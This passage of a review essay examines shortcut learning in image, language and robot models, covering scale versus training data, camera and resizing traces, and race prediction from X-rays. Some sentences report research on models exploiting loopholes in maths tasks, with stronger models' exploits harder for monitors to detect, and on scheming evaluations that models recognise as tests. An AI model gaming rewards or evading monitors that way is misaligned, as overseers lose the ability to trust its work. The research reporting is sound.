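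A feature's utility does not depend on whether people intended the model to use it, so extra capacity should help a model learn a weak shortcut just as it helps with a weak intended feature. This is an inference, because the language-model experiments varied how rare a task was and did not test faint cues present in every example. Huang and colleagues also did not test larger models than these.

A feature may also begin to form before it visibly improves performance. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually acquired internal features while still performing poorly, then suddenly mastered the task. Training can therefore produce a feature that brings little immediate gain, at least when the feature is a step towards something more useful.

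*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that four families of open language models matched a theory in which every feature is already present, but the features overlap and interfere with each other. Wider models have less interference. Under this theory, scale would sharpen a model's existing representations of faint cues instead of adding new representations. Whether the model relies on those cues would remain an open question.

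Regularisation might suppress faint cues. *Predicting with High Correlation Features* (2019) proposed a form of it that, on an artificial dataset, made a model less sensitive to features only weakly correlated with the answer. However, the common ridge penalty, which adds up the squared weights, does not target a large set of faint cues. If a model gives each of the 400 cues a weight of 0.05, the squared weights add up to 1, the same as for a single conspicuous cue with a weight of 1. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights would be 20 times as large for the faint cues as for the conspicuous one.

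In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), an ordinarily trained classifier put weight even on pixels that correlated very weakly with the answer. Its accuracy on ordinary test images also rose as the researchers made more of the weak features available. Ordinarily trained classifiers can evidently use faint cues, at least in simple image tasks.

### Repair leaves the shortcuts nobody noticed

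Developers repair the shortcuts they find, so those that remain are disproportionately hard to notice. Suppose a model has 12 shortcuts that its developers could notice and 8 that they could not. Repairs remove nine of the noticeable shortcuts and, by luck, two of the hidden ones. The number of hidden shortcuts falls from eight to six, but their share of the total rises from 40% to 67%. This share rises whenever repairs remove a larger fraction of the noticeable shortcuts than of the hidden ones, even if the model has no more shortcuts than before and is no more capable.

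*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) balanced a set of logic problems so that features such as token counts no longer gave away the answer. The paper acknowledged that even after this change, models "may still exploit higher-order features or artifacts".

Repair can also create a new shortcut. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined language-model agents trained to resist malicious instructions and found that they had learned to react to trigger words instead of judging the threat. The same difficulty arises with tests of language models. This matters because, as OpenAI notes, more capable models seem more aware of their situation. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes a procedure in which a model explains why a scenario looks like a test, an editor model uses those reasons to rewrite the scenario, and a grader judges it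 again. The editor can therefore work only on cues that appear in the explanation.

Scale can make this selection worse only if shortcuts become harder to notice as models improve, and there is some evidence that they do. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained models to exploit loopholes in mathematics tasks, then had other models check the trained models' written reasoning for signs of this. Stronger models' exploits were harder to detect because their reasoning was better. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that spurious associations lead language models to make confident, consistent errors that standard detectors miss, and that these errors persist as models get larger.

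The main objection is that one repair can remove many shortcuts at once, including some nobody has found. Filming a robot's demonstrations in twenty new kitchens would break its dependence on the lamp, and probably on the spacing of the plates and the camera's compression too. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* provides evidence from adversarial training, which trains a model on images that an algorithm has altered slightly to mislead it. The resulting networks gave weight only to a small number of strongly correlated features, and nobody had to name the weakly correlated ones. The training penalties that Puli and colleagues tested in 2023 also don't require anyone to name the shortcuts.

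But each of these repairs has limits. Adversarial training discourages reliance on cues that small changes to the pixels can reverse, which excludes cues such as the way someone lays a table, since reversing that would mean moving the plates. Resistance to altered images is also an imperfect sign that a model has stopped using hidden features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some of these images fool a model without using any such feature. Developers may also hesitate to remove weak features, since doing so can lower accuracy on ordinary tests. And filming in new kitchens doesn't remove a cue that is the same in all of them, such as the demonstrator's habits.

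The selection argument is therefore strongest when developers fix named shortcuts one by one, and weaker when they vary training conditions broadly without first identifying what is wrong.

### Human perception stays where it is

People do not get better at seeing or describing features when a model gets larger. If better models use finer or stranger features, more of those features will be ones that people cannot see or describe.

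Linsley and colleagues have the most direct evidence that image models are moving away from human vision. They asked people to highlight the parts of an image that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these with the parts that influenced a model's answer. The match improved with accuracy, then dropped sharply among the more accurate models. Models' resemblance to the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex also rose with accuracy, then fell once accuracy on a standard image test passed about 70%. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) had already found a trade-off between accuracy and human-like strategies across 84 networks.

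But people may still be able to name the cues behind a different strategy. The features Linsley and colleagues list include background textures and labels, and their pictures show models relying on watermarks. People can name all of these once they know where to look.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested more directly whether people can understand what models respond to. They extracted features from six image models and showed participants images that activated each feature. Some participants then clicked where they thought the feature would appear in a new image, and others described it. On a scale where chance is 50, people scored 86 for a model trained conventionally on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of about the same size. People also agreed less with each other when describing the general-purpose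 models' features.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. However, their results do not show that greater capability made features harder to interpret. Interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on any of three tasks, although six models are too few to rule out a correlation. DINOv3 was one of the most capable models and also among the easiest of the general-purpose models to interpret. Of the two conventionally trained models, people located the larger one's features more accurately. The best predictor of interpretability was whether a feature responded to a small, definite region of the image. A feature that people cannot describe may also be part of the intended concept rather than a shortcut.

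The evidence on size is similarly mixed. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025), larger models matched human perception less well, as did models trained with stronger regularisation or more heavily altered images. Techniques for improving generalisation may therefore move a model away from human perception. However, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) notes that scale has made models behave more like people in some perception experiments, even as other measures of resemblance declined. Even tiny networks can also detect some cues that people miss.

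Instruments can help people detect things they can't perceive unaided, and some cues are less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that some apparently meaningless patterns are entangled with recognisable features, which may make them easier to interpret. Other patterns were artefacts of the dataset and had no connection to such features. For those, the heat maps that researchers use to see what influenced a model can be unreliable, as *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) points out.

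Another option is to train models to use the parts of an image that people consider important. The 2022 study of 84 networks did this with a method called harmonisation, which made the models' strategies more human-like and improved their accuracy. People have to mark the relevant regions, but they don't need to list the irrelevant cues. However, a model could still rely on irrelevant cues within the marked regions, since the camera's compression leaves traces inside the outline of the mug as well as around it.

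## Whether size or training data decides reliance on known shortcuts

Some researchers think the training data and the training objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) do more than scale to raise or lower reliance on known shortcuts. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi tested 18 image models in *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) and concluded that reducing reliance on backgrounds requires better data "rather than mere scaling".

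The case for this view starts with the fact that a model can only learn shortcuts that are in its training data. If the photographer places the lamp at random, no model can use it to predict where the mug's handle is. If the lamp is usually on the handle's side, large and small models can both gain by using it, and more photographs by the same photographer would not make it less reliable.

The training objective determines which patterns are useful for a model to learn. Almost any pattern in text, including the habits of particular writers, helps a model that learns by predicting text, but far fewer patterns help a model rewarded only for correct answers to new arithmetic problems.

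There is also some evidence that different models share weaknesses. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 image models and measured, for each kind of object, how much accuracy fell when the usual misleading cues were missing. The drops tended to be largest for the same objects across models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of diverse models. That leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so the choice of model still mattered.

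If this view is right, a model's shortcuts should change little when only its size increases, and a lot when only its training data changes.

### Larger language models and planted cues

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted shortcuts in prompts given to two versions of GPT-2 and four models from OPT, Meta's open family. Each prompt contained four labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The researchers added a neutral word, or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to every example with one of the labels, then added it to new reviews that should have received the other label. Although the word didn't change the meaning of the reviews, it cut the larger GPT-2 model's accuracy on one set of them from 63% to 22%, far below what guessing would achieve.

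Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models use such shortcuts more. On average, the planted word lowered the smaller GPT-2 model's score by only 1 percentage point and the larger one's by 34. But the smaller model started at 50% to 52%. It had barely learned the task from the examples, so it is not surprising that it didn't learn much of the shortcut either.

The OPT models are a better test because all four could do the task. Averaged over the four datasets, their accuracy fell by these amounts:

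| OPT model | Drop with planted word (points) | Drop with planted sentence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 18.9 | 32.9 |

With the word, the largest model accounts for nearly all of the increase. With the sentence, there is hardly any trend, and the largest model lost the least on product reviews.

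A prompt is a small training set, and in these prompts the planted cue matched the label perfectly, so a model that learns better from examples might also learn the cue better. The models also picked up a less obvious cue when the researchers rewrote examples in Shakespearean or Biblical English, though a person could easily name that cue.

### Longer reasoning and better examples

Developers can also give a model more computation by letting it write out more reasoning before it answers. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested nine models this way, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. They varied only the length of each model's reasoning.

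In one task, the models predicted the grades of 500 students from details such as study hours, sleep and stress. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 for longer reasoning, its predictions followed study hours less closely and sleep and stress more closely, and its errors grew. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B improved, and several others showed no clear trend. When the models chose how much to write, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly did worse in their longer answers.

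Every model became more accurate when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their real grades, and for most models the length of the reasoning no longer mattered. Claude Opus 4 kept using study hours however long it reasoned. According to Gema and colleagues, the models used the grades of the example students who most resembled the new one as a guide.

Examples in the prompt led Tang and colleagues' models to use a shortcut, but led these models away from one. If you count the examples in a prompt as data, both results fit the view that data matter most. Increasing a model's size and lengthening its reasoning also seem to have different effects. Gema and colleagues tried several older tasks on which larger models had done worse, and found that longer reasoning did little to hurt performance.

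### Animals in front of the wrong background

CLIP models learn to match images with captions, so they can classify a picture by choosing the best-matching label. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested them on about 13,000 wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal. Each animal appeared against a background on which CLIP usually did well and another on which it did badly. One small CLIP model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow but only 71% on grass.

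The table gives some of their results. The models, from smallest to largest, are B, L, H, G and bigG. LAION-2B is a collection of captioned images from the web, and DataComp-1B is a smaller, more strictly filtered collection.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy, easy background | Accuracy, hard background | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| L | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
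| H | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 |
| G | LAION-2B | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 |
| bigG | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| B | DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| L | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Size made a difference. With the same training data, the largest model's drop was about half that of the smallest. But the L model trained on the filtered data had a smaller drop than bigG trained on the unfiltered data, so better data reduced the drop at least as much as several steps up in size. Adding more data of the same kind had little effect. The B model's drop was 20.9 points after training on LAION's collection of 400 million images and 20.0 points after training on the collection of 2 billion.

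Wang and colleagues built their test from photographs of only those animals for which one small CLIP model lost more than 5 points when the background changed. The test therefore captures a small model's weaknesses, and it would probably miss a shortcut that only a larger model had learned.

### Higher accuracy or less reliance?

A smaller drop may only mean that the model recognises more animals. Suppose a model recognises the animal itself in a fraction f of the photographs. In the rest it guesses from the background, and on easy backgrounds the guess is right with probability b. On hard backgrounds the guess is always wrong. Then

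accuracy on easy backgrounds = f + (1 − f)b

accuracy on hard backgrounds = f

drop = (1 − f)b

The drop shrinks as f rises, even if b stays the same. The model can get better at recognising animals and still depend on the background just as much when it fails to recognise one.

You can estimate b by dividing the drop by the error rate on hard backgrounds. For the models trained on LAION-2B, it is 0.43 for B, 0.47 for L and 0.46 for bigG, and for the L model trained on DataComp-1B it is 0.47. Under this crude model, larger size and better data made the models fail to recognise the animal less often, but didn't change what they did when they failed. Fewer answers therefore depend on the background, so reliance falls on average. But the improvement might not last if the photographs became harder, for instance because the animals were further away.

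Agarwal and colleagues measured how often the background of an image drives a model's mistakes. Their method hides one group of similar image patches at a time and measures how much the match between the image and the label weakens. If the patches that matter most lie outside the object, they count the answer as driven by the background. They used an image editor to place 33 kinds of object in 20 settings. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the background drove 16.9% of the L model's mistakes, 16.4% of H's and 17.8% of bigG's. When they made the objects smaller, these shares roughly doubled, to 35.5%, 33.8% and 32.7%.

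Training data made little difference in this test either. Among L models trained on four different datasets at the same image resolution, the share of mistakes driven by the background ranged from 15.7% to 17.1%. Agarwal and colleagues recommend better data partly because models trained on filtered datasets relied less on backgrounds, but the advantage is slight at this size.

They also question whether backgrounds explain the drops in accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured. One CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the animals on easy backgrounds and 46.6% on hard ones. The background caused 6.2% of the mistakes on easy backgrounds and 7.3% of those on hard ones, which is 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each group. These mistakes therefore account for only about a tenth of the difference in accuracy. In most of the other mistakes, the model mistook one animal for a similar one, such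 as a jaguar for a cheetah.

This probably underestimates the role of the background. A jaguar's usual surroundings may help the model distinguish it from another spotted cat. Without them, the model may look at the animal and still choose wrongly, and the method would count the mistake as a confusion between animals. Removing the background is a more direct test. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) did this with OCCAM, a technique that isolates the object. For two of the stronger CLIP models, gaps of around 10 and 6 points remained between easy and hard photographs. The hard photographs must also be harder for these models for some other reason, such as the animals' poses.

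Another result in favour of scale has the same ambiguity. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling real examples of a category from images that contained only misleading cues. They were also better at telling real examples from images of unrelated objects, so the first improvement could be part of a general gain in accuracy.

### How easily a network can extract a feature

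The clearest evidence that data can change reliance on shortcuts comes from experiments that keep the network the same. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish between a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the right answer, and its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. The handle may be more predictive than the lamp, but the lamp is more available because it is large and bright.

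They generated artificial cases with two features. The intended feature indicated the right answer 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so less often. Since neither was perfect, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. They therefore defined a network's shortcut bias as

bias = the network's reliance on the shortcut − an ideal classifier's reliance on it

In one experiment, the shortcut was right 85% of the time but its signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on it much more than they should have.

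Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for a simple network with one hidden layer. Let a be the strength of a feature's signal, and let μ be the number for which Φ(μ) equals the feature's predictivity. If the shortcut has the stronger signal, the network leans towards it when

a(shortcut) × μ(shortcut) > a(intended) × μ(intended)

A predictivity of 90% gives μ = 1.28, and 85% gives μ = 1.04. The network therefore relies more on the less reliable feature once that feature's signal is about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. The rule depends on several approximations, including a very wide network, and it gives only the direction of the bias. The same analysis found no such bias in a linear network.

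Image networks behaved similarly. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers, on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network tended to use the circle's colour, even if the square's colour was more reliable. In photographs of birds, they had the bird predict the label 99% of the time and varied how often the background did. The network was more sensitive to the background than an ideal classifier. Removing parts of the background or its colour made the network better at classifying birds on misleading backgrounds.

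However, when the data stayed the same, deeper networks had more shortcut bias. So size did matter, and it had the opposite effect to the one in the CLIP models.

### Why exceptions can count for little

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) examined how an imbalance in the training data makes a shortcut more available. They divided the data into groups. In the mug example, there would be two large groups, in which the lamp agrees with a handle on the left or on the right, and two small groups in which it disagrees. For a linear network, they showed that a group's influence on the trained network is

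w = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the data, m is the distance of its average member from zero, and v is the average variance within the groups. The formula assumes that the groups point in perpendicular directions and that training minimises the squared error.

Suppose each large group contains 47.5% of the photographs and each small one 2.5%, and that m is 1. If v is also 1, the influence is 0.32 for a large group and 0.02 for a small one. If v is only 0.01, the figures are 0.98 and 0.71. The exceptions therefore have much more influence when the photographs within each group resemble each other, but real photographs usually vary a lot.

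Lim and colleagues showed that the shortcut can still dominate even with the margins controlled in the way Puli and colleagues proposed, because the imbalance remains. In Lim and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18 and real images, shortcuts were less predictive than the intended features but more available.

### Changing how a model learns

How a model is trained can also change its reliance on shortcuts, even when the network and data stay the same. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets how large a step training takes when it adjusts a model's weights. They tested models on the moons and stars from the first section, but with the location shortcut failing in 10% of the training pictures. They also used digits whose colour indicated the correct answer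 in 97.5% of cases, as well as real faces and birds. Across networks and datasets, higher learning rates made the models rely more on the intended feature.

Barsbey and colleagues connect this with confident mistakes on the exceptions. Training penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the exceptions have more effect on the model's weights. The researchers also suggest that hidden shortcuts may explain why large learning rates help in ordinary image classification, where nobody has planted a shortcut.

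*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares several training objectives for language models. One test added a hint, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. On addition problems, the hint lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 99.8% to 82.6%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 99.6% to 97.8%. On multiplication and most other tasks, it barely affected either model. The two models differ in much more than their training objective, so this comparison is weak evidence about the objective's effect.

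Fu and colleagues also followed models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. As training went on, the models' answers came to depend more on their written reasoning and less on spurious correlations. Learning from human ratings or from another model's answers did not have this benefit. This fits the idea that the objective determines which regularities are worth learning. But the benefit depends on the quality of the check, since the experiments with loopholes in mathematics tasks showed that models can learn to exploit a flawed one.

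*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) varied data, objective and size together. The researchers trained small models to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. In the original data, the answer had a correlation of 0.43 with the number of times the conclusion was mentioned. Adding pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers reduced this to 0.08. The researchers also tried an objective that taught each model both to answer directly and to write out its reasoning.

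On problems of familiar size and depth from a different generator, the balanced data raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 7 points when the models also had the new objective, but made no clear difference without it. On larger problems with longer chains of reasoning, the balanced data raised accuracy by about 8 points with or without the new objective. With all these changes in place, deeper models' direct answers came close to matching their step-by-step answers. Depth was evidently useful once the shortcuts were weaker, but this doesn't establish whether it would have reduced reliance on the original shortcuts.

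### Robot data from many laboratories

Developers of general-purpose robots often combine demonstrations from many sources, and each source may have its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues identify two problems with such collections, too little variety within each source and too much difference between sources. For example, if every object from one laboratory is the same colour, the robot can use colour to work out which laboratory's task to carry out.

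A simple calculation shows how the two problems combine. Suppose two laboratories contribute equal numbers of demonstrations of different tasks. Each spreads its camera angles evenly over w degrees, and the centres of the two ranges are d degrees apart, where d is no greater than w. The total variation distance between the angles is then d/w, so a policy that goes only by the camera angle can identify the task with an accuracy of

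½ + d/(2w)

If the centres are 30 degrees apart and each range covers 30 degrees, the angle always identifies the task. If each range covers 60 degrees, the accuracy falls to 75%, and at 150 degrees it is 60%. Moving the centres closer together also lowers the accuracy. The formula includes neither the number of demonstrations nor the size of the policy.

This explains why a larger collection may not help if the additional demonstrations come from the same setups. Moving the camera between demonstrations may be an easier remedy than recording many more of them. The book-pulling robot's improvement also came from a change to its data.

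### Why the results conflict

Some comparisons change several things at once. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that a CLIP model trained on 400 million images was more sensitive to backgrounds than CLIPpy, a related model trained on 12 million. The two models also learned in different ways, so the amount of data may not explain the difference. Similarly, Tang and colleagues' larger GPT-2 model was more vulnerable to the planted word than any of the OPT models, all of which were bigger. Only comparisons within one family, such as the CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, come close to isolating the effect of size.

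The tests also involve different shortcuts. Wang and colleagues' photographs test only shortcuts that troubled a small CLIP model. They found that the same photographs caused much less trouble for models trained on ImageNet, an older collection of labelled images, but those models may have relied on different shortcuts.

Even the careful comparisons give conflicting results, and availability may explain part of this. Both the intended feature and the shortcut may be easier for a larger model to use, so its reliance on the shortcut depends on which improves more. A small CLIP model can already recognise snow or water, and a larger one mainly gets better at recognising the animal. The small OPT models could already judge film reviews, with about 90% accuracy on one dataset, and the largest got better at learning a planted word from four examples. The planted sentence strongly affected even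 the smallest OPT model, which may be why its effect hardly grew with model size.

This explanation is speculative, and it does not obviously account for the deeper networks that Hermann and colleagues found to be more biased. But it does predict that reliance on a cue too faint for a small model to use can grow more with scale than reliance on a cue that every model can already use.

### What each view can claim

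In one family of image models trained on the same data, larger models lost less accuracy when objects appeared in front of unusual backgrounds. This gives some support to the view that scale makes shortcuts rarer, but it is not yet enough to show that larger models stop using the background when the object is hard to see.

People could name every cue in these experiments, so none of the results shows models moving towards cues that people cannot find. Those who expect shortcuts to become subtler can still argue that greater ability does not reliably protect a model from shortcuts. A model that learns better from examples may also learn a misleading cue better, and longer reasoning can draw a model towards weaker predictors.

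The view that training data and objective matter more than size has the best experimental support, because researchers repeatedly changed how much a model relied on a shortcut without making the model larger. However, the stronger claim that size hardly matters does not fit the CLIP results or the effect of depth. Most of the experiments that changed reliance also began with a shortcut that the researchers had planted or already knew about, and it is much harder to rebalance the data without knowing which cue to balance.

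## Whether models use cues that people cannot perceive

The argument that scale makes shortcuts subtler needs evidence that models respond to cues that people do not see even when they look for them. Researchers have searched for such cues in ordinary photographs, large photo datasets, medical scans, and lists of numbers that a language model wrote.

### Traces of the camera and the file

Compression traces like those in the mug example exist in real models. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other programs to use. They included CLIP-type models, conventional classifiers, and self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. The researchers compressed photographs at six settings and trained a linear probe to identify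 the setting from the embedding. With some CLIP-type encoders, the probe was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It also passed 80% when identifying one of three levels of sharpening or resizing.

Cameras are harder to study because people photograph different things with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues collected about 356,000 photographs with recorded camera settings and covered the middle 95% of each one, so that the probe could not rely on what was pictured. The probe had to use the remaining border to identify which of nine manufacturers made the camera, a task where guessing would be right 11% of the time. It was right more than 20% of the time with every CLIP-type encoder, and more than 30% with some.

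Ramos and colleagues describe many of these differences as subtle or invisible to people, but they did not test this on viewers. Mild compression is probably invisible, but people might well notice the strongest sharpening.

To see whether such traces could change an answer, Ramos and colleagues had a simple program label each test photograph based on the training photographs with the most similar embeddings. Suppose the test photograph shows a mug. In the first arrangement, the training photographs of mugs have the same compression as the test photograph, and all the others have a different one. The second reverses this, so only the photographs of other objects share the test photograph's compression. The pictures show the same objects both times, so any difference in accuracy must come from the compression.

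The difference was large for some encoders, and the CLIP-type encoders were the most sensitive. Compression had the greatest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. But when the researchers assigned the settings at random, accuracy was only slightly lower than when every photograph had the same setting. The trace misleads the program when it correlates with the categories, so an ordinary robustness test, which alters all the test pictures in the same way, would have missed the problem.

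This is evidence that the system relied on the trace as well as encoding it, although the conditions were artificial. The researchers rearranged the training photographs around each test photograph, and such an arrangement would rarely occur by accident. Labelling by similarity also lets every property of the embedding affect the answer, whereas a classifier trained on the same embeddings might learn to ignore the trace.

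In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then asked each encoder to find a photograph's partner. An encoder that was nearly perfect at this could fall below 85% when all the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the original photograph, because it sometimes ranked a different object above the same object taken with the other camera. People may be able to see some of the differences between an old camera and a recent phone, so this result is clearer evidence of a cue that people neglect than of one they cannot perceive.

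### Why some encoders keep the traces

The self-supervised models were the least affected, and Ramos and colleagues suggest that this is because of their training. Developers alter each picture heavily and reward the model for giving the altered versions similar embeddings. This does little to make the model encode fine details that the alterations destroy. Developers usually train CLIP-type models on almost unaltered pictures.

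To test the explanation, the researchers trained a CLIP-type model with and without such alterations, which were random colour changes, conversion to grey, and blurring. With the alterations, the probe was much worse at detecting how a picture had been processed, and the processing influenced the labels much less. The model also retained less information about the camera, though this effect was less consistent. None of the alterations varied compression directly, which supports the earlier point that broad changes to training can weaken a cue without anyone having to name it.

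Heavy alterations do not fully explain why some models retain less information about compression. SigLIP retained less than other CLIP-type models even though its developers did not use heavy alterations. Ramos and colleagues say they cannot identify the cause, partly because many developers keep their training data private.

Size does not explain the pattern either. The encoders ranged from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, and the largest was one of the self-supervised models, the group that generally retained the least information about processing. Ramos and colleagues also measured how often a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same kind of camera, smartphone or not. Among six encoders, the rate was highest for a CLIP model with 304 million parameters, at 70%, and lowest for the largest, a conventional classifier with 632 million, at 53%. The models also differ in training,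 and the researchers did not analyse size separately, so size could still have a smaller effect.

The researchers could easily name the cue because they chose it. They already knew that cameras and file formats leave traces, and they checked for each one. An experiment like this can only test cues that researchers already suspect.

### Which collection a photograph came from

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, started with a task that networks could do for unknown reasons. They mixed photographs from three large collections and trained a network to identify which collection each one came from. The collections were YFCC, drawn from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, drawn from captioned images across the internet; and DataComp. Developers had tried to make all three collections broad because they use them to train general-purpose models. After training on a million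 images from each, the network identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

As a control, Liu and He divided one collection at random into three sets and gave the network the same task. The network could memorise small sets perfectly, but on new images it scored about 33%, which is chance level. The high accuracy on the real collections therefore came from differences between them.

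Liu and He also tested people. Twenty volunteers, all with a background in machine learning, each classified 100 images. They had unlimited time and could browse the labelled training images freely. Their average accuracy was 45.4%, and only two scored above 50%. The 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest. This comes closer than most studies to showing that people cannot find a cue, because the volunteers searched with a stated set of tools and mostly failed. However, those tools did not include any way of measuring the images.

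The task did not require a capable network. The standard network had 27 million parameters and scored 51.4 points above chance. One with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%, or 39.1 points above chance. That is about three quarters of the standard network's margin, while the volunteers achieved about a quarter. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 77.8%. Larger networks did better, with diminishing returns, but people and networks differed here mainly because the networks could use fine differences between pixel values, which even a very small network can do.

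### How researchers later named most of the cue

Liu and He suspected that the network might be using compression or colour artefacts, so they retrained it on images they had blurred, recoloured, shrunk or covered with noise. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%. They concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces, but that the form of the bias remained "largely unclear".

Two years later, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found a low-level trace that these changes would not reliably remove. They were struck that a network with 7,000 parameters could beat people at a task that supposedly required understanding what pictures show. They measured the original sizes of the images and found very different distributions in the three collections. Networks usually receive every image at one standard size, but resizing leaves traces of the original size.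 Shrinking a large photograph averages neighbouring pixels, while enlarging a small one adds estimated pixels in between, and each process leaves its own fine texture.

They tested this in several ways:

- **Meaningless images.** They gave trained networks 1,000 artificial textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Three networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, about half went to CC.
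- **An extra resizing step.** They shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the standard size, so that all the images went through a more similar process. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.
- **Only the traces.** They shrank each image, enlarged it again, and subtracted the original, which left what the resizing had changed. Networks trained on these leftovers scored 88–89%, slightly better than on the images themselves.

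The textures are the most convincing evidence of the three, since they contained no objects and the networks' answers changed with size. The leftovers are weaker evidence about texture alone, because resizing damages sharp edges most, so the leftovers would still show the outlines of objects. The extra resizing step removes real detail along with the traces, so the fall in accuracy may exaggerate the role of resolution. But Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that this step does not remove the traces entirely, so some of the remaining accuracy may come from the traces.

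Saleknia and Sabokrou estimated how much the collections differ in content by sorting the images into three groups by the similarity of their DINOv2 embeddings, without using the collection labels. The groups matched the collections 47% of the time. Larger versions of DINOv2 did no better, although they were much better at sorting images of ordinary objects by category. Saleknia and Sabokrou infer that the real differences in content are small. But this method finds the biggest divisions among images and could miss a minor, consistent difference in content, so the 47% figure may underestimate how much the content differs.

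Some differences in content remain, and people can name them. The correctly grouped CC images often showed people, clothing and indoor scenes. The DataComp images looked like product photographs, and the YFCC images were mostly outdoor views. Liu and He's volunteers had already mentioned clothing samples, products on white backgrounds and scenery. They seem to have noticed much of what a person could see in the pictures but missed the traces of resizing.

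Once researchers had identified image size as the source, people no longer needed a network to see the difference. Saleknia and Sabokrou printed a selection of images at their original relative sizes and say that this makes two of the collections almost trivial to tell apart, though they offer it as a demonstration and did not measure how well people do. Still, it shows how a cue that people cannot perceive can become one they can name, because the invisible texture left by resizing came from the original image size, which anyone can read off the file.

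### Race in chest X-rays

Researchers have had less success identifying a cue in medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, and they still did well on X-rays from hospitals not included in training. They also predicted race from CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

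Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category, so they had no reason to expect one anatomical feature to account for these results. They compared several possible explanations by predicting race without the images:

| Information available to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Recorded diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | up to 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |

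The researchers also degraded the images. Networks kept much of their accuracy when a filter left only the finest detail, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. The networks also did well when a filter left only coarse structure, until the image became very blurred. Removing the brightest areas, which include bone, made little difference. In most cases a network could predict race from one ninth of the image almost as well as from the whole. The information therefore seems to be spread across the image and across both fine and coarse detail, as it would be if many faint cues contributed. That would also explain why removing one suspected cue at a time had so little effect.

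When the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of disease, its AUROC was only 0.75. This result fits a more ordinary explanation, that networks use signs of disease more than the recorded diagnoses suggest. This may be because an X-ray shows how severe a condition is, and a recorded diagnosis does not. But balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, and a smaller training set could also have lowered the score.

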